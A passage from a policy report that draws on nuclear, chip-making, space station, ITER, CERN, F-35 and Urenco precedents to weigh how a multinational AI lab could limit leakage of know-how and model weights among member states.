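The team also understood the American bomb well enough to change the design twice, first because of worries about safety in flight. The final design had a gap around the core, which compressed the core more strongly. The United States had kept the documents and stopped helping, but 19 people had taken home enough knowledge to start a national programme.

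### A. Q. Khan's blueprints

Abdul Qadeer Khan relied much more on documents. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium-enrichment company. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at great speed to separate out the isotope needed for bombs. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, blueprints that Khan stole from a Dutch laboratory launched Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and seeded similar efforts in North Korea, Iran and Libya. Accounts of the case commonly add that he took lists of centrifuge-parts suppliers.

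A list of suppliers can make up for some of the practical skill that a blueprint doesn't convey, because a government can order difficult parts from companies that already know how to make them. Iraq did this on a large scale before the 1991 Gulf War. According to MacKenzie, it bought furnaces for casting uranium and a press suitable for making explosive lenses, mostly from Western companies. Such orders can also alert other governments to the programme, and other governments did intercept some of Iraq's.

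Khan must have remembered useful things from his job, but no single employee could have known every skill needed to run an enrichment plant, so Pakistan had to train other people. It had similar trouble with the bomb itself. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion, the technique of using explosives to compress the bomb's core.

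The one advantage blueprints have over experienced people is that the thief can copy them again for someone else. Britain's Los Alamos veterans, by contrast, could work for only one programme at a time.

### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers built in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and completed early that year. The article depends heavily on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Neither the Chinese government nor Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, commented.

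The two people said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' intimate knowledge of the technology. The team included recently retired ASML staff born in China. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. China's wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad offered bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000, plus help buying a home.

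Reuters did not report that the recruits had brought stolen documents. The project also relied on hardware, salvaging parts from older ASML machines and buying others second-hand. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and earned a bonus for putting one back together, while a camera at each desk recorded their work. The recordings could help the project teach one person's practised skill to others.

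In December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers had struggled to obtain optics like those of Carl Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. ASML's engineers could not fully supply the expertise to make such optics, presumably because much of it was held by Zeiss's staff. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 would be only five years after the prototype, whereas ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercially available chips.

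In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that a complete EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). According to The Economist, ASML says it knows the location of all 340 EUV machines it has made, and many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole machine was transferred. Some think related components may have reached China through suppliers or other companies. If so, the engineers' memories would account for less of the prototype's success.

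### How much of AI know-how is tacit

AI techniques can be much easier to pass on than any of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some are tuning tricks that a person can explain in a few sentences. Software also avoids many of the manufacturing problems that held up the British. A thief who copies a training program has the same program as the lab, although getting it to run on different hardware may still take a lot of work.

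Training a frontier model also takes judgement. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a lab can afford only a few full-scale attempts. When a long training run becomes unstable, researchers have to decide whether to wait, change the settings or start again, and they learn to do this partly by seeing earlier runs fail.

Spending by the Chinese company DeepSeek gives a rough idea of what that experience costs. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The hardware had other uses, so the difference doesn't measure the cost of failed experiments. Still, the final run was probably a small part of the total expense.

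A returning researcher could save a national programme much of the remaining work by telling it which ideas had already failed. The lab may have taken months to find out that a promising method breaks down at scale, but the researcher can often pass on that result in one sentence. The judgement needed to rescue an unfamiliar training run is harder to pass on, and a programme would have to hire people who have it.

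Governments clearly want such people. A Saudi royal allegedly urged Alfozan to leave OpenAI for a project at home, and the proposed bridge-power lab would recruit in much the same way. Researchers who joined it from American companies would bring their experience. These examples don't show how much of the researchers' value comes from a former employer's methods and how much from general talent. A study like Collins's would help if it traced which AI labs had reproduced a method and whom they had hired or talked to before doing so.

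Individual AI techniques probably depend much less on tacit knowledge than bomb-making or lithography does, but running a whole frontier training programme may depend on it nearly as much as those two do. If so, a group of departing staff from different teams could be much more useful to their government than the same number from one team. A multinational lab should worry most when a member state calls many of its nationals home at once.

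### What a year's leave would achieve

Some employers pay departing staff to stay out of the field for a while so that their knowledge goes out of date. How well this works depends on how quickly the field moves. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months. At that rate, after a year a leaver's methods would need about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power as the newest ones.

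This rate may no longer hold, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) still put the gain from algorithms at roughly threefold a year, which is almost the same. The table also gives the result for faster and slower progress.

| Length of leave | Halving every 4 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
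| 2 years | 64 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |

A factor of 2.8 would matter to a rival company at the frontier, but much less to a government that is far behind. Suppose a member's national programme is three years behind the joint lab. At the eight-month rate, it needs about 23 times as much computing power for the same result. A researcher who returned after a year's leave and passed on everything they knew could still cut that to 2.8 times, an eightfold reduction. The members with the weakest programmes at home would therefore gain a great deal from returning staff even after a long wait.

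Some insights also stay useful much longer than the average. Knowledge of how to organise a large training run probably goes out of date slowly. After a year away, the researcher might lose some practical skill but still easily remember the most valuable facts.

### Who could enforce a promise after someone goes home

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set period. California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce such clauses against employees. A multinational lab could write its own rules into its treaty, but it would have to define "rival". If the definition covered every government AI programme and every company working on large models, some researchers would have almost nowhere else to work.

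Paid leave is fairer and easier to enforce. The lab could pay a leaver's salary monthly and stop if they took a forbidden job, without going to a foreign court. But a government could offer more than the lost salary, as China reportedly did for chip engineers. A seconded official's home government would have to keep its own employee away from AI work, and would probably be tempted to consult them informally.

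A lasting duty of secrecy lets people work wherever they like, provided they don't reveal what they learned. It suits facts that remain sensitive for years. But a breach is hard to prove, because a researcher who suggests a good method may have remembered it, read about it or thought of it independently. Member states may also regard well-trained returning staff as part of what they paid for. The treaty would need to specify which methods people may use after returning home, because otherwise the duty would be too broad to obey.

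ASML's experience suggests that a contract is weak protection once someone has left the country. The company binds its staff to confidentiality, but Reuters found that these agreements had been hard to enforce across borders. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, and aliases make tracking them harder still. In 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support.

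In a multinational lab, the leaver's home government might benefit most from a breach and also control the courts that were supposed to punish it. The treaty could make the government itself liable by forbidding members to employ recent leavers in their national AI programmes. A government that broke the rule could forfeit its deposit, as it might for recruiting spies among the staff. The rule would discourage open recruitment of well-known researchers, whose new jobs are hard to hide, but would do less against a secret programme like the one in Shenzhen.

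The lab can give people reasons to stay without relying on a foreign court. Two Chinese employees of ASML told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had approached them since at least 2020, and both still worked for ASML. Good pay, interesting work and secure residence for their families would give AI researchers reasons to refuse similar approaches. The lab should also offer retiring staff reasons to refuse, because the recruiters in the ASML case reportedly targeted retired engineers, who still had sensitive knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints. It could keep such people on as paid advisers if they agreed to take no other AI work. Some researchers will still go home to look after their parents or help their country, and they will take what they know with them.

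## Export rules and technology control plans in ITER, the International Space Station and CERN

Governments that build something together have to agree on what each may lawfully learn from the others. The International Space Station, ITER and CERN have done this with members or partners that distrust one another. The station joins the United States and Russia with Canada, Japan and eleven European countries. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has China and India as members as well as the United States and Russia. CERN worked for decades with Russian institutes. The founding treaties of the station and ITER let a government withhold information where national law forbids the transfer, and CERN's lets a member do so where it believes its security is at stake.

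### The space station's marked documents

The *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad) makes each partner responsible for designing, building and running the parts of the station it supplies. Each partner owns those parts and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own astronauts. The United States coordinates the whole station and makes sure the parts fit together.

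Article 19 requires partners to transfer technical data that both sides consider necessary for the work, so neither can demand a document that the other considers unnecessary. Data about interfaces, integration and safety normally passes without restriction. For example, a European module has to fit the American port it is attached to, so both teams need to know the port's dimensions and the loads it can bear, but not how the other side makes its pumps. If a partner needs detailed design or manufacturing data for one of these purposes, the owner supplies it but may mark it.

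An export-control or proprietary mark can limit a document to the receiving agency and its contractors, for station work only, unless the owner agrees otherwise in writing. Partners share classified data only if both sides agree, and the receiver must protect it at least as well as the owner does. A partner that leaves the project is still bound by these duties. But Article 19 sets no penalty for misuse, and a marked document can reach many recipients, because anything sent to the European Space Agency counts as sent to all the European partner states and the agency's designated contractors unless the sender specifies otherwise.

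For intellectual property, the agreement treats each module as the territory of the state that registered it. If an American astronaut invents something in the Japanese module, the invention counts as made in Japan. For European modules, any European partner may treat the work as done on its own territory. These rules settle whose patent law applies without having to establish what each astronaut contributed.

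### When a conversation counts as an export

American export law controls technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, anyone in the United States who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner is treated as having exported it to that person's country. The Commerce Department defines that as the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A conversation or a look at the equipment can count as a release. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee or asylum status. It also exempts published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish.

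A company that wants to discuss controlled technology with foreign partners may need a licence first. For technology on the US military list, the State Department has to approve a technical assistance agreement, which names the foreign parties and the subjects that Americans may discuss with them. NASA also needed licences for the International Space Station. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed those licences after members of Congress raised concerns about the safeguards.

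A technology control plan turns these legal conditions into workplace rules. It lists the controlled items in a joint project, the people who may see each one, and the rooms and computer folders where they are kept. It also explains how to handle visitors and whom to ask when in doubt. Staff usually sign it before they start work.

### An engineer's day under a control plan

Giulia, an imaginary Italian engineer, works for a European company that has sent her to an American contractor in Houston. She is responsible for the seal between a European module and an American port. The contractor's licence lets its staff discuss the port's interface and the seal's performance with her, but not how the contractor makes the seal or the design of the equipment behind it.

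Giulia's badge identifies her as a foreign national and opens the team's office but not the workshop. At nine she opens the interface drawing, which she may see without restriction. At a meeting an hour later, a colleague starts to explain why a pump near the port vibrates. The chair stops him because the pump's design is outside the licence. He may tell Giulia how strong the vibration is at the port, since her seal has to withstand it. The same rule applies at lunch, when nobody is chairing the conversation.

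In the afternoon a test shows that the seal leaks when cold, and Giulia asks how the contractor cured the rubber. The export officer can't let anyone answer until the government amends the licence, which may take weeks. Meanwhile, he approves a short note giving the lowest temperature at which the seal holds. The note carries an export-control mark, so Giulia may not forward it to a supplier in Turin that the licence doesn't name. She leaves her work laptop in the office when she flies home that evening, because taking it to Italy would count as an ordinary export.

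Her deskmate was born in China but is a permanent resident of the United States. He may enter the workshop and study the pump.

The plan depends on people recognising a controlled subject mid-conversation, and it slows the project whenever a problem crosses the boundary. It works tolerably well because Giulia can do most of her job with measurements taken at the port. Compartments rely on similar summaries, but a control plan separates people by legal status as well as by task.

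### NASA and China

Since 2011, Congress has attached a separate restriction to NASA's funding, known as the Wolf Amendment. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises the activity or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it meets certain conditions. One condition is that the activity poses no risk of China obtaining technology or data with implications for national or economic security.

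The amendment doesn't cover multilateral activities or ban individual Chinese scientists from conferences, but cautious officials have read it more broadly. In 2013 the organisers of an astronomy conference at a NASA centre turned away Chinese applicants. Wolf objected that his law did not require this, and NASA reversed the decision. Managers of a multinational lab would also be tempted to exclude anyone whose status was unclear, because they could be penalised for an unlawful disclosure but probably not for an unnecessary refusal.

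China was never a station partner. The restriction may have protected some American technology, but it did not stop China from later building its own station.

### What ITER's members bring and what they create

ITER's members supply most of the reactor as finished components rather than money. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, calls these contributions in kind, a term that also covers seconded staff. Each member has a domestic agency that can order the parts from the member's own industry, so members spend much of their contribution at home and their companies learn to make the parts. A member can also deliver a working component without teaching the others how to manufacture it.

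The agreement separates "background" intellectual property, which a member had before the project or developed outside it, from "generated" property, which comes out of the project.

| Type of knowledge | Who owns it | What the other members get |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a member | That member or its contractor, under national law | Free licence for publicly funded fusion research; commercial fusion licence on terms as good as any outsider's |
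| Generated by ITER's own or seconded staff | The ITER Organization | Free licence for fusion research; commercial licence on equal terms |
| Background, not confidential, built into a component and needed for ITER | Its original owner | Free licence for publicly funded fusion research |
| Background trade secrets and know-how, built into a component and needed for ITER | Its original owner | The owner's best efforts to sell either a licence or the same component |

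Under the rule in the last row, a member can contribute while keeping a secret. The ITER Organization gets a free licence to use such secrets, including manuals and training materials, to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep them confidential. The other members may get only the chance to buy the part.

The definition of intellectual property also has a gap, because it can include know-how only "in written or otherwise documented form". An engineer who learns by helping to install a Russian magnet takes home skills that these licences don't cover, much as the British bomb-makers took theirs home from Los Alamos.

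Article 20 of the ITER agreement requires members to use anything they receive or generate through the project "solely for peaceful purposes". They may not pass it to a third party for use in nuclear weapons or for any other non-peaceful purpose. But members are free to use technology they developed independently, and after some years it may be hard to prove where a technique came from. The agreement provides for consultation and mediation, but disputes go to arbitration only if the parties agree. It gives no one the power to inspect a member's military laboratories, so the peaceful-use clause relies largely on members keeping their word.

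Russia's position in ITER shows how hard it can be to withdraw access from a full member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia remains in the project despite EU sanctions, with a 9.1 percent share, and that it supplies gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with electromagnetic waves, and one of the large magnet coils that shape the plasma. ITER's rules do not allow the other members to expel Russia, and they cannot change the rules without its consent because every party must ratify an amendment to the 2006 agreement.

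Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, argues that ITER gives Russia access to advanced technology with possible military uses, and that the project's immunities weaken sanctions control. According to the summary in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), she says CERN's break with Russia proves that the main obstacle to such a break is a lack of political will, not the law. Her concern about dual use is reasonable, though the summary gives no example of Russia diverting technology. Her comparison with CERN is weaker because Russia was never a member there.

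### CERN's open results and its break with Russia

CERN has avoided most of these problems by choosing work that it can publish, which leaves few scientific secrets for a visiting physicist to steal. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars CERN from any involvement in "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Member states must help people and scientific information move between them, but no state has to share information if it thinks doing so would harm its security. CERN still has to follow export rules for some equipment, such as electronics built to survive radiation.

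The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, declares that its results can be used only for peaceful purposes, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). JINR is trying to restrict what readers later do with its results, whereas CERN restricts its own work, which it can control.

CERN ended its cooperation with Russia as a political sanction, not in response to spying. Its council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The cooperation agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The council decided to end the agreement, and it expired on 30 November 2024.

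About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, including several hundred from JINR, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Estimates of how many were affected by the end of cooperation vary. Swissinfo's *CERN to expel 500 Russian scientists from November 30* gives a figure of 500. The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported on the eve of the deadline that fewer than 350 still belonged to Russian institutes, and that most of them did not live in Geneva. Some scientists had already moved to other employers, which may explain part of the difference.

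Those who did live there lost their right to stay when their contracts ended. They had to return their residence cards, though under CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation* many had a "courtesy period" of two months to settle their affairs. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. CERN helped them look for new employers, giving priority to people essential to running the accelerator or experiments. About 90 found posts with institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. Around 100 doctoral students had to leave, but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

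The council cut off institutions but did not exclude people by nationality, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could continue as before. This kept some valuable staff, but it would not stop someone from secretly working for Moscow. CERN could accept that risk because it publishes its results anyway. Its managers worried more about losing know-how than about leaking it, and spent months moving tasks from departing Russians to colleagues. The break also left CERN and its partners to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of planned contributions to upgrades.

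CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), which runs until January 2030, but allows no new joint projects or participants. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, objects that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions. Russia also provides nearly 80 percent of JINR's budget. Supporters of the agreement want to preserve a link for after the war. For a lab with real secrets, an exception this large would defeat much of the purpose of cutting ties.

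### A trained model has no docking port

Some parts of a multinational AI lab would be as easy to divide among members as the station or the reactor. Members could contribute data centres, chips and electricity in kind. A member that used the finished model through an interface would see only its answers, much as Giulia sees only the measurements at the port.

Training, by contrast, combines the members' data and methods in a single set of weights, and each training example can slightly change many of the same numbers. Japan could not pick out the weights that came from its data the way it can pick out its module on the station. Proprietary markings, which let a member restrict who reads a document, can't be attached to the document's effect on a model.

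The station's rule on territory would not help much either. A single training run might use data centres in three countries, and copies of the trained model could run in all of them. ITER's distinction between background and generated knowledge would help settle who owns what. But researchers constantly adapt old techniques, so after a year or two members would probably argue over whether one of them had brought in a valuable method or they had invented it jointly.

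Developers can train some components of a model separately and join them later, so the model could be partly divided among the members. But the members would lose some of the benefit of pooling their data, and anyone who obtained the complete model would still have every component. The F-35 fighter programme and the uranium enrichment company Urenco give partners unequal access to a shared technology in other ways.

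CERN's solution is even harder to copy. If the lab published its weights, states that had paid nothing could use them, including for military purposes. A ban on military work would also be less effective than in particle physics, because the same general-purpose model can both write civilian software and help plan a cyberattack.

### American controls on model weights since 2025

The United States tried to bring model weights under its export rules in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls these limits the first of their kind.

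The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained 18 close allies, including all eight countries that would join the United States as founders in Forethought's plan. China was in the third tier, where officials would presume that an application should be denied, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The founders could therefore probably have worked within the rule, but it would have been an obstacle to Forethought's hope of admitting China later. Cloud companies also had to be careful. If they helped train a covered model for a customer based outside the favoured countries, they had to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, or risk aiding a violation.

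The government withdrew its support for the rule in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department promised to replace it later, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). But the announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations. After GAO issued a decision on the non-enforcement policy in 2026, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule "remains codified and legally in effect" and that they should keep checking their transactions against it.

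By the end of June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commerce Department had also asserted jurisdiction over an AI model itself, rather than only its weights or source code, and had treated giving someone access to the model as an export. Mayer Brown calls both steps novel. If the claim stands, a researcher in Tokyo who uses a controlled model in Virginia could receive an export even though no weights leave the building. The lab would then also need a licence for access through the interface, which had seemed to be its one clear boundary for export control.

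Anyone planning a lab in late 2026 would have to allow for the unenforced rule, the newer claim and the speed at which American policy has changed. Forethought's project would be especially exposed because half its computing capacity would be outside the United States. Copying weights from an American data centre to a Dutch one would be an export, and showing controlled source code to a German colleague in California could be a deemed export. Under a treaty modelled on ITER's or the space station's, the United States could refuse either transfer under its own law without violating the treaty.

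The other founders could ask for a standing authorisation that covers the lab's sites and staff, written into American law before they pay for the data centres. Congress could still repeal it. The founders would be safer if they already held a usable copy of the weights on their own territory, but an American export official would be reluctant to approve that.

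## Access by tier and sealed technology in the F-35 and Urenco

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with money from eight allies. Allies that paid more got more influence over the design, but none got the aircraft's source code. Urenco, whose centrifuge designs Khan stole, later equipped plants in the United States and France with centrifuges that the operators may run but not open. A multinational AI lab could borrow from both arrangements by letting a few members hold the weights and methods while the rest only use the model.

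### What each F-35 partner paid and received

Partners could join the development phase, which began in 2001, at one of three levels. The table lists the terms recorded in GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003).

| Level | Contributions | Staff in the programme office | What the country could use project data for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Britain, $2.06 billion | 10, some in senior posts | Designing, making and supporting any version of the F-35 |
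| II | Italy, $1.03 billion; Netherlands, $800 million | 5 Italian, 3 Dutch | Italy: the same work on two versions; Netherlands: one version and the older F-16 |
| III | Turkey, $175 million; Australia and Canada, $150 million each; Denmark and Norway, $125 million each | 1 per country | Only work under the development agreement |
| Outside participants | Israel and Singapore, about $50 million each | None | No data rights, but programme updates and studies of their own requirements |

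The eight partners together covered about 14 percent of the phase's estimated cost of $33 billion. Britain helped choose the main contractor and got some of its military needs into the aircraft's requirements, while Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements. The levels made less difference to what partner staff could read. They all had equal access to most of the programme's unclassified database, though some files were open only to particular working teams and others only to Americans.

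Paying more did not guarantee a country's companies more work, because they had to compete for contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2010) reports that five partners complained about their share of the work in 2003 and 2004 and threatened to reduce their participation or buy European fighters. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, had already bypassed open competition at least once by promising a foreign company enough work to cover much of the return its country expected.

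The levels applied only to development. The production agreement had no levels and divided costs by the number of aircraft each country planned to buy. If members of an AI lab paid extra for a higher tier, they would want the treaty to specify how long that tier lasted.

The lab would also have to resist pressure to relax its own restrictions. Some US defence officials told GAO that the F-35 programme's goals had influenced decisions about which technology to release, and that the goals should have been adjusted to fit the release policy instead. Managers of a joint lab would have a similar incentive to make exceptions whenever a restriction delayed a training run.

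### Britain's dispute over the source code

Britain wanted operational sovereignty over its F-35s, meaning the ability to maintain and upgrade them without American help. In 2005 a House of Commons committee questioned whether Britain should stay in the programme without assurances of this (Moore, Young, Ito et al., 2010, *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*). In March 2006 British and Australian officials told Congress that they would not sign the production agreement unless they were sure of getting the technology they needed (FlightGlobal, *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*). Lord Drayson, Britain's procurement minister, said that otherwise "we will not be able to purchase these aircraft". The Washington Times (2006) reported that without full access to the software, Britain's jets could be "switched off" without warning.

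On 26 May, Bush and Blair announced a settlement. In *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2006), they agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft and would keep operational sovereignty over it. They also agreed to protect the programme's sensitive technologies. AFP reported in *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) that this had apparently ended a row over software codes, although the statement did not mention the codes. Drayson signed the production agreement on 12 December, saying he had received "the necessary assurances", according to FlightGlobal.

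In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, said the United States would not release the source code to any partner. Instead, an American facility would develop software changes and send upgrades to everyone who flew the jet. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* cited reports that Washington was backtracking on a promise Bush had made to Britain. He had promised certain abilities, not the code itself, so the United States could argue it was keeping his promise. Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of getting the rest.

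*US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) suggests one reason for the refusal. An observer of the programme worried that the United States had no way to know whether it could trust citizens of other EU countries who worked for the British. According to the article, Britain was unlikely to leave because it had already committed so much money and political capital. Britain had more bargaining power before it signed in 2006, and a member of an AI lab would similarly do well to settle its access rights before paying for a data centre.

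The ban on sharing code also applied to Israel, which adapted its jets without access to the code. When it ordered its first F-35s in 2010, it sought a version that could carry Israeli electronic-warfare equipment, communications and weapons. The resulting F-35I connects an Israeli communications system to the aircraft through an agreed interface. Israeli engineers can update their system without reading or rewriting the American software, though they depend on the Americans to keep the interface working.

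### What an owner can do without the code

Countries without the source code cannot read the whole program to look for hidden functions, nor can they independently change the jet's core software. Britain, for example, has had to wait for an American software upgrade before it can use some of its own missiles on its F-35s. These countries can still fly the jet wherever they choose, use weapons the software already supports and do much of their own maintenance. They can also test how the jet behaves, but a test is unlikely to reveal a function that only a rare signal triggers.

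The jet also needs mission-data files, which help it recognise enemy radars and other threats in a particular region. An F-35 can fly with old files, but it may fail to identify a new radar, and its pilot may fly too close to it. Some partners prepare their own files in joint laboratories, but these were set up at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, so those partners have still depended on access to an American base.

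The F-35 programme tracks parts and maintenance with a logistics system called ALIS, which it has been replacing with ODIN. ALIS was designed to send data from each country's fleet to a central hub run by Lockheed Martin in Texas. This data can reveal how often a country flies its jets and how many of them are fit for combat. After partners objected, the programme developed a tool that lets each country withhold some data. Suppliers still need some fleet data to know which parts to send.

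### Turkey's removal and the alleged kill switch

Turkey was a full partner in the F-35 programme, and its companies made hundreds of parts for the aircraft. Turkey also bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States feared that operating the system near F-35s would help Russia learn to detect them. In July 2019, days after the first S-400 parts arrived, Washington announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme. It kept the jets already built for Turkey, still on American soil, and sent Turkish trainees home. Congress later restricted funds for delivering F-35s or related equipment to Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020).

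The United States could exclude Turkey from the F-35 programme because it controlled the aircraft, the training and the software, whereas the members of ITER cannot expel Russia. The programme then had to find new suppliers for the Turkish parts. An AI lab could even more easily cut off a member that used its model through a service, since there would be no hardware to recover.

In early 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could disable exported F-35s remotely. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* traces it to social media. Canada and Portugal were reconsidering the F-35 at the time, though Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* notes that neither country's leaders mentioned a kill switch. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) linked the fears to the Trump administration's stance on the war in Ukraine.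 On 18 March the American office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) described the statement as an attempt to reassure foreign partners.

Switzerland's defence department said that nobody could block its F-35s remotely and that it needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a kill switch. A secret switch would also put American jets at risk, because an enemy might discover it and use it against them. But foreign owners cannot confirm the denials by reading the source code.

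Gizmodo's headline goes too far in claiming that the F-35's software demands "amount to the same thing" as a kill switch. A remote switch would ground a whole fleet immediately, whereas a country that lost American support could keep flying with the parts and data it had. It could probably fight a short war, but its jets would become less effective as threat data aged and spare parts ran out. Dependence on updates and parts is therefore most dangerous in a long conflict. A country can reduce this dependence by stockpiling parts, but a stockpile would not protect it against a remote switch.

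### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

Urenco's three founding governments agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. They later allowed sales abroad under strict conditions. A 1992 agreement with the United States prepared the way for a Urenco plant that opened in New Mexico in 2010. A 2005 treaty with France let Areva, the French nuclear company, buy half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges. Areva's new plant at Tricastin, in southern France, started production in 2011.

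Both plants received the centrifuges as black boxes. ETC makes the parts in Europe, and its own specialists assemble and install the machines. Each plant's staff control the flow of uranium gas and monitor the equipment. Staff with the right clearance may enter the centrifuge halls, but the machines remain closed and the operator does not receive the information needed to make them. Regulators get the information they need to license each plant and check its safety.

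Maintenance rarely threatens this secrecy, because a centrifuge can spin for many years without anyone opening it. The plant's staff can service the surrounding pumps, pipes and electrical equipment. If a centrifuge fails, they can isolate it and leave the others running, and only the supplier's specialists examine its inner parts. The centrifuges' durability also limits the supplier's power over the customer. If ETC refused further help, the operator would struggle to add or replace centrifuges but could probably go on enriching uranium for years.

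Areva accepted these terms even though it owned half the manufacturer. It wanted to replace an old gaseous diffusion plant that used enormous amounts of electricity, and buying proven centrifuges was quicker than developing its own. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment experience. The seal mainly protected commercial secrets and kept the technology from spreading further, so neither country had to give up an important military capability.

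### Tiers in an AI lab

AI companies already offer governments different kinds of access. Under OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments, OpenAI must directly approve any access to its models or intellectual property, and it assesses the risks before each new deployment. Partner countries would invest in Stargate, its data-centre project, according to OpenAI (2025). Separately, OpenAI has set up trusted-access arrangements for its cyber tools with eight named countries, including Japan and Poland, and with EU institutions. Unlike these governments, which are customers, members of a joint lab would own it.

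A joint lab could have three tiers. Members in the lowest would use the model through a service, much as OpenAI's partners do. They would get a frontier model without paying to guard its weights or having to find people to train it. They would mainly fear losing access during a dispute, as Turkey did with the F-35. They might also suspect that the members holding the weights were giving them a weaker version. Those members could also learn a great deal from a defence ministry's questions, which reveal more than the F-35's maintenance records do.

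Members in the middle tier would run a sealed copy in their own data centres, with hardware and encryption that stopped local staff from reading the weights. Their questions could stay in the country, and the copy might keep working if the connection to the lab failed. But the copy would go out of date much faster than a centrifuge, and without updates it could be far behind the frontier within two years. The lab's leaders would also worry that a host that held the machines might eventually break the seal.

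A few members would hold the weights and methods, so they could inspect and modify the model and carry on if the others left. They would also have to pay for most of the security and trust one another not to steal or misuse the weights. Restricting the weights to them would reduce the number of people who could take a copy. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* notes the argument that models available only through an interface pose fewer national security risks. Members in the lower tiers could still distill the joint model by training their own on its answers, though this would usually capture only some of its abilities.

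The lab could reassure the lower tiers by giving them an older or weaker model to keep, so that a government that lost access to the frontier model would still have something to run. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes a similar step by OpenAI, which included models with downloadable weights in its countries programme. The fallback would have to be useful enough to matter but weak enough that the lab could tolerate its being copied, and members would probably disagree about how capable it should be.

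### Whether equals would accept a sealed model

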